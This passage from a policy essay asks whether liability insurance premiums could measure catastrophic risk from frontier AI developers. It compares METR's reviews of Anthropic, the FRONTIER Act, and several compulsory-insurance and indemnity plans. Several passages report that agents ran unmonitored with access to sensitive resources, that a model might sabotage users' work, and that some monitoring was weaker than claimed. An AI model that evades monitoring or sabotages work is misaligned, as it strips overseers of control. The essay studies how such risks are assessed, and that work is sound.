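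A larger policy would be of limited help. With a limit of $20 billion, the pandemic would add $800,000 a year to the expected payout, and a tenfold increase in its probability would add another $7.2 million. But the insurer would also need a return on the capital behind the policy. If it charged at least 2 percent of the limit, its lowest price would be $400 million, and it might not raise that price even if the pandemic became ten times as likely.

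### What only the developer knows

An insurer that wanted to price these events anyway would need evidence under the developer's control. Insurers sometimes audit or monitor a client directly, as LawAI notes, but the outside scans that cyber insurers use can't show how a model behaved in a private test.

The underwriter would want all the results of the developer's internal evaluations, including those the developer chose not to publish. A good average score on a published test would reveal little about the rare failures that matter most. The underwriter would also need to know who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what would stop an intruder or a dishonest employee from taking them.

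Incident logs may be even more useful, because they record near misses for which nobody can file a claim. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* disclosed that unmonitored agents had operated without restrictions and with access to sensitive resources, and that the company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists both incidents. They happened inside the company, so an insurer that relied on lawsuits and news reports might never have heard of them.

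Unreleased models are another problem. Anthropic's report covered an internal model that the company judged slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5. An underwriter who sets an annual premium in January has to either guess which models the company will be running by December or demand the right to change the price.

### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can learn with special access. For its March review, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. It also had its own evidence, including measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete and preliminary results from unreleased evaluations.

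In May, METR examined Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Although Anthropic supplied additional non-public material, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support this claim. METR published an original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An outside reviewer with access to non-public material can evidently find weaknesses in a developer's case and may get the developer to correct them.

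The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues dealt with misalignment in high-stakes settings, the category whose risk rating Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low". METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer with only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

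METR could not establish that the models were safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement with Anthropic may also not last long, because limited capabilities offer less reassurance with each new model. An insurer with the same evidence would have had to turn a best guess into a number, which might have looked much more precise than the evidence behind it.

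### A second opinion on the same documents

If an insurer and a developer rely on the same documents, their errors will overlap. Suppose each estimate of a risk has an error with variance *σ²*, measured on a logarithmic scale, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two errors. The average of the estimates then has an error with variance

$$
\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2 .
$$

If two estimates are each typically off by a factor of 10 and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by a factor of about 5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the average is typically off by a factor of about 8.6. If the errors are identical, averaging doesn't reduce them.

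An insurer could add something even without new evidence, because it has less reason than the developer to read the documents optimistically. METR's May review shows that an outsider can read much the same material as a developer and reject its conclusion. But even a sceptical reader with money at stake cannot correct for an incident that nobody recorded. An insurer can also threaten to withdraw cover over a false answer, but in cyber insurance that threat works best for frequent losses, and it would do little to deter a developer from hiding signs of a very rare catastrophe.

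The premium would be a largely independent estimate only if the insurer, or an assessor working for it, chose its own evidence. The insurer or assessor would need to test the models itself, including unreleased ones and versions without their usual safeguards. It should be able to select logs at random, since a developer that chooses the examples can leave out the worst ones. It would also need to interview staff without their managers present and receive prompt notice of serious incidents and new models during the policy year.

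Developers might accept some of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, as described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether missing evidence matters without seeing the evidence.

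A premium could be useful in a similar way, since it would summarise confidential evidence in a number that the developer could publish safely. Developers would still have reasons to withhold evidence from insurers. As in cyber insurance, they might fear that victims would use the insurer's files in court, and they could switch to an insurer that asked for less evidence unless every insurer demanded the same access.

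An insurer would probably hire METR or a similar group to do the technical work, because few underwriters can test a frontier model. The premium would then depend heavily on the assessor's judgement, much as the price of a hurricane bond depends on the modelling firm's estimate. Treating METR's review and the premium as separate confirmations would count some of the same evidence twice. If METR's methods could not detect a higher risk, an insurer that hired METR would likely miss it too, however much money it had at stake.

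## Proposals to make frontier developers buy cover

If the law required developers to buy cover, an insurer could demand the kind of access METR had and would lose money if it misjudged what it saw. Weil proposed such a law in July 2026 as an alternative to independent verification organisations, giving insurers the job of those private firms, which would check developers against safety goals chosen by the state. Under the leading versions of the verification plan, each developer would pick and pay its own verifier.

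The government would license the insurers, set a minimum amount of cover and check that they could pay claims. It would not have to judge which models were safe. An insurer could write safety rules into the policy and base the premium on a model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer deploys it.

Weil accepts that product testing can work even when manufacturers pay for it. The people who buy a kettle are mostly the people it might injure, so they prefer a brand that has passed an honest test. But a rogue model might attack a company that has never dealt with its developer, and the developer's customers have much less reason to pay for that company's safety. Weil thinks car insurance is a better precedent. Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, and insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on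 how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

Policies would last a year and cover everything a developer does. A new frontier training run, a public release of a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated would trigger a fresh assessment. Because a training run alone would be enough, the insurer would reconsider the price before any customer used the new model. For smaller changes, the insurer could adjust the premium afterwards, as workers' compensation insurers do when they compare an employer's estimated payroll with its actual payroll. If the insurer charged by computing power, a developer that had paid $20 million and then used 50% more than it forecast would owe another $10 million, whether or not its work had become more dangerous.

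Critics doubt that anyone can estimate AI risk precisely enough to insure it. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and they can set it high where evidence is limited. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses. This is a good argument that insurers could sell the cover, but it weakens the case for treating the premium as an estimate of risk, because a deliberately cautious price gives only an upper limit.

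Because Weil doesn't expect the premium to reflect extreme risks, he would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks the premium leaves out. He still expects insurance to have some indirect benefit for those risks, because better security, containment and monitoring reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes.

The plan also depends on liability law. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that compulsory insurance would stop tracking risk if developers weren't liable for the harm they caused. If a new legal shield protected developers in nine cases out of ten, the correct premium would fall by about nine tenths, even though the models would be as dangerous as before.

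### The bills on licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would adopt the rival plan, while no bill before Congress would adopt Weil's plan as it stands. The act's verification rules would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risk adequately, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the report.

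The bill's liability rules are nearly the reverse of Weil's proposal. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier that had assessed the model only for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that an earlier discussion draft also shielded verifiers.

The government would still have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Fathom, the nonprofit behind much of the verifier plan, wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, and this rule would give them a reason to care about those outcomes. But the stake is fairly small. A verifier that earned $5 million a year in profit from a developer and expected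 to keep the work for ten years would have at most $50 million at risk. An insurer that had sold a $2 billion policy would have 40 times as much at risk.

Weil thinks an amendment could add insurance to the bill. Congress would also have to rewrite the immunity clause, because he wants insurers to be liable for false assessments. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve generally applicable laws. Ordinary negligence suits against developers would presumably still be possible.

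The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later action. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors of unfinished bills must then reintroduce them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November election results could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

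Some states have considered private certification of AI developers instead. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general, but Weil reports that it failed. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. None of these measures would produce a premium, and legal protection like that proposed in California would make any premium less informative.

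OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not previously backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Supporting audits doesn't commit OpenAI to accepting more liability or buying insurance. Either would cost a developer much more than an audit by a verifier that victims can't sue. Weil writes only that some developers are open to well-designed government requirements.

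### A shallow mandate and a deep one

The effect of compulsory insurance would depend on what the law required. Trout compares two versions and rejects the one in which many developers and users of AI must carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, insurers may add exclusions, and any insurer can provide the cover.

Insurers would probably sell this cover readily. Several would compete for the new market, and some might charge too little to win customers and collect claims data. They would exclude catastrophes where the law allowed it. Elsewhere, catastrophes would be a small part of a broad policy. An insurance insider told Trout that insurers might at best form a working group on these risks. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. The law would then produce premiums for chatbot errors at ordinary businesses, but almost no outside price for the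 danger of frontier models.

The version he favours would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or failures that spread through many AI agents. They would need an AM Best rating of A or better, and a captive that insured only its parent would not qualify. Because the first claim might cost $2 billion, insurers would have to study how a catastrophe could happen rather than sell a cheap policy and correct the price after claims came in.

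Insurers might not sell the cover these proposals would require. After talking to insurers, Trout concludes that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects the market to fail for limits well above $500 million. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and professional cover for technology companies costs 0.3 to 3 percent.

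If nobody sold the required cover, the law would halt frontier development. Trout calls that a "pyrrhic victory", so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as American reactor operators did for damage to their own plants. If developers refused, the government would threaten to make insurers sell the cover together through a joint underwriting association, a pool formed with regulators' approval when the ordinary market fails. Trout expects either arrangement to become a monopoly.

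### Would a monopoly still give a market price?

A monopoly insurer would avoid some of the problems that competition causes. No rival could skip inspections or undercut its price, so the winner's curse would disappear. It could also keep the benefit of its safety research, because customers couldn't take the lessons to a cheaper insurer. Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

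Insurers can also distinguish between customers. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers, which has a near-monopoly, gives reactors engineering ratings that correlate with Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports and with the industry's own confidential safety index. This is good evidence that a monopoly can rank its customers sensibly, but it also suggests that the ratings partly duplicate what other inspectors already know.

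The overall level of its prices would be much less informative. A developer that must buy from one insurer can't go elsewhere if the premium is ten times the expected loss. Regulators would probably have to approve the price, which would then reflect their judgement too. In a compulsory pool, some insurers would be selling cover unwillingly, so the premium wouldn't show the price at which they were willing to take the risk.

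A mutual would probably charge less, but its members would be the developers whose estimates the premium was supposed to check. They would choose its directors and might lend it engineers, which would improve its technical knowledge but make it more likely to share their blind spots. Most of the money at stake would be the developers' own. If five developers owned the mutual equally and one caused a $2 billion loss, that developer would bear $400 million of it through its share.

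If developers insured each other through a mutual, they would all want a low total premium, especially if they sincerely believed the danger was small. But each would want the others to pay more of it, and would know enough about the technology to argue for that. Differences between members' premiums might therefore be fairly good evidence of relative risk, even if the total reflected little more than the industry's own opinion. The mutual could get a more independent price by buying reinsurance from companies that developers didn't own, and the government could require it to publish what it paid.

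Trout also argues that negligence law could give a monopoly insurer a reason to discourage safety improvements. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with industry practice, so improvements could raise the standard for all the insurer's customers and lead to more claims. If the insurer discouraged such improvements, its premiums might stay low even as the models became more dangerous. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

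### What would the premium imply?

A developer that bought $300 million of catastrophe cover at the prices insurers mentioned to Trout would pay between $18 million and $30 million a year. To estimate a probability from that premium, an outsider has to guess what multiple of the expected loss the insurer charges. Investors in catastrophe bonds received a little over twice the expected loss in mid-2026 and about nine times when hurricane bonds were new, so a range of two to ten seems reasonable.

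If every claim uses up the whole limit, the implied yearly chance of one is

$$
p = \frac{\text{premium}}{\text{limit} \times \text{price multiple}} .
$$

| Rate on line | Yearly premium | Chance if price is 2 times expected loss | Chance if price is 5 times | Chance if price is 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $18 million | 3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | $30 million | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The estimates run from 0.6 to 5 percent a year. Over ten years, that is a 6 to 40 percent chance that a given developer has a covered loss of at least $300 million. If the average claim used only a third of the limit, the yearly chance of a claim would be 1.8 to 15 percent.

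Even this range overstates how reliable the prices are. They came from conversations rather than policies, and apply to an unspecified developer that nobody had inspected. They mostly reflect how insurers treat a large risk they know little about. After testing a particular developer's models, an insurer might quote a lower price or refuse to quote.

Better evidence could narrow the range, but it wouldn't show how likely a much larger disaster is. Two developers could each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a loss of $300 million or more. Suppose one in 10,000 of those losses is a $1 trillion catastrophe for developer A, compared with one in ten for developer B. All their other losses are exactly $300 million, and the insurer always pays up to its limit.

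| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss of at least $300 million | 1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $4 million | $1,003 million |
| Expected payout with a $300 million limit | $3 million | $3 million |
| Premium at 6 times the expected payout | $18 million | $18 million |
| Expected payout with a $2 billion limit | $3.0 million | $4.7 million |

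Developer B causes about 250 times as much expected harm as Developer A, but both pay the same premium for the smaller policy. B might even pay slightly less, because a trillion-dollar catastrophe could leave no working court or solvent insurer. If such a catastrophe had a one in five chance of doing so, the expected payout on B's policy would fall by 2 percent and the expected payout on A's would hardly change.

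The larger policy would reveal some of the difference, a real advantage of Trout's deep mandate, because B's expected payout would be 57 percent higher than A's. But at 6 percent of the limit, the policy would cost $120 million a year, and the loading could easily hide an extra $1.7 million in expected claims.

Weil argues that the same precautions prevent small and large losses. This could help if B's danger came from careless security, because B would probably have more ordinary accidents too, and its premium would rise. The argument fails if B's model is better at designing viruses, because both developers could have equally secure computers and equally good monitoring, and only B's model would give a terrorist much help.

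### Paying for losses above the limit

Other proposals deal with the losses that insurers leave out. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make developers pay for one another's catastrophes. If the developer responsible could not pay all the damages, the others would cover the rest in proportion to their own riskiness. With *D* as the damages, *A* as what the responsible developer can pay and *r* as each other developer's riskiness score, developer *i* would owe

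$$
\text{bill}_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}\,(D-A) ,
$$

where the sum covers every developer except the one responsible. If damages were $100 billion and the responsible developer could pay $40 billion, four others with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would owe $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion.

Before a disaster, the plan would produce only the developers' risk scores. Friedman suggests calculating them with a formula similar to the one American regulators use to charge banks for deposit insurance, using inputs such as computing power, the number of model parameters and AI revenue. Those inputs measure size better than safety, so a large, careful developer could score worse than a small, reckless one. Because developers could be billed after a disaster, each would have a strong reason to find out how dangerous its rivals were. If developers bought insurance against those bills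 or formed a mutual to share them, outsiders might learn something from the premiums, which would depend on the risk of very large losses.

The other developers would back the promise with their own money, but an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of all of them just when they had to pay. Friedman also worries about when the others should have to start paying. If a developer must go bankrupt first, it keeps a strong reason to be careful. But bankruptcy might pass its staff and models to a less scrupulous owner, or destroy a company close to an important safety discovery. Requiring the others to pay earlier would avoid these risks but weaken the developer's incentive to be careful, unless it had to repay them later. The others would also seldom have to pay if courts seldom held developers liable.

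A federal backstop could cover larger losses than the industry can. Weil mentions the terrorism programme as a model and notes that Congress could choose a cap above $100 billion. If the government charged nothing in advance, as in that programme, the backstop would produce no estimate of the danger, and taxpayers would bear any cost the government didn't recover. If the government charged a fee, the fee could be an estimate, but officials would have to work out the amount. The old federal indemnity for reactors shows how crude such fees can be. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, explains that the government set the fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by designing a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely.

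Trout proposes a government indemnity program with fees based on expert opinion. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do. Each year, it would ask experts, including the developers, how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute would be to cause each type.

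Nobody can check most of these answers, so Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

$$
\text{information score} = \ln\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{share the group predicted}} .
$$

Suppose the question is whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000. The group predicts that 20 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. "Yes" then scores 0.41 and "no" scores −0.13. The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the chance is high will expect more people to share that view than the rest of the group predicts, and so will expect to earn most by reporting it.

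Developers would have a conflicting reason to give low answers, since these could reduce their fees. Trout suggests paying much more for honesty, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second option might lead a developer to exaggerate the risk, because it would gain from raising its rivals' fees. Trout would therefore make sure that most respondents were independent experts, and would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. The method has the advantage of letting a developer reveal what its secret evidence implied about the risk without revealing the evidence. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

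Of the three plans, only this one would directly charge for the difference between A and B. If each trained one model a year and the experts knew the true probabilities, the fee for the trillion-dollar catastrophe would be $1 million for A and $1 billion for B. But the experts won't know the true probabilities. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth put it at 25 percent or higher. Trout's questions to experts would be more specific, so their answers might vary less.

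When experts disagree, the fee depends heavily on how the government combines their estimates, and that choice could change the fee more than years of safety research. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of the trillion-dollar catastrophe at 1 in a million and the other ten put it at 1 in 100. The mean is about 1 in 1,000, which gives a fee of about $1 billion. The median is 1 in a million, which gives a fee of $1 million.

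Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. This could put a price on an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the actual harm was probably small. Trout objects that judges and juries would have to guess how close a catastrophe had been, and that their guesses would vary widely. He also thinks developers might decide that spending on lawyers would protect them better than spending on safety.

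| Plan | Number available before a catastrophe | Who chooses it | Who pays above the insurance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | Each developer's share of a possible bill | Legislators or regulators, through a formula | The other developers |
| Backstop with no advance fee | None | Nobody | Taxpayers, at least at first |
| Backstop with an advance fee | The fee | Government officials | Taxpayers |
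| Expert-priced indemnity | A fee for each training run | Surveyed experts and a government agency | Taxpayers |

None of the people choosing these numbers would lose their own money if the numbers were too low. The surveyed experts come closest, because their pay depends on their answers. But that pay is based on what other experts say, not on whether a disaster happens, so they could all be paid well for making the same mistake.

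### Publishing the underwriter's estimate

Weil's disclosure rule could reveal more than the premium alone does, because it would separate the insurer's expected loss from the loading added to it. Buyers of catastrophe bonds get the same separation from the modelling firm's estimate of expected loss.

The rule could also extend to losses that the policy doesn't cover. It could require an insurer to publish the chance that a developer's losses would pass $300 million, $2 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Developers A and B might look equally likely to pass $300 million, while B would look a thousand times as likely to pass $1 trillion. However, the insurer would have no money at stake in the $1 trillion comparison, so there it would be in much the same position as a verifier.

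Publishing the estimates could also lead insurers to understate them. Developers would prefer an insurer that described them as safe, even at the same price. An insurer that privately expected a loss of $12 million could please them by publishing an expected loss of $3 million and calling the $9 million difference a charge for uncertainty. The premium would limit only overstatement, since an insurer that wants to make a profit can't credibly publish an expected loss above its price.

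Liability for false assessments is supposed to prevent such behaviour, but a court would struggle to show that a probability was false. If an insurer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and one happened the next year, the estimate might still have been reasonable. The court could more easily check whether the insurer used the same figure to set its reserves and buy reinsurance, and whether it left out evidence it had. Liability based on these checks would punish insurers for hiding what they believed, but not for honest mistakes.

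Weil describes disclosure as normal for insurers, which already file their rates and forms with state regulators. But Trout expects the first sellers of this cover to be surplus lines insurers, which generally don't have to file rates. A new law would therefore have to require disclosure and specify how much of it the public could see.

The FRONTIER Act could produce published estimates without any insurance. Under the bill's definition, catastrophic risk is adequately controlled when a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. A verifier that applied this test seriously would have to form some view of the probability. The bill doesn't require a verifier's report to include a numerical probability, but it would let the Commerce Department add reporting requirements by regulation.
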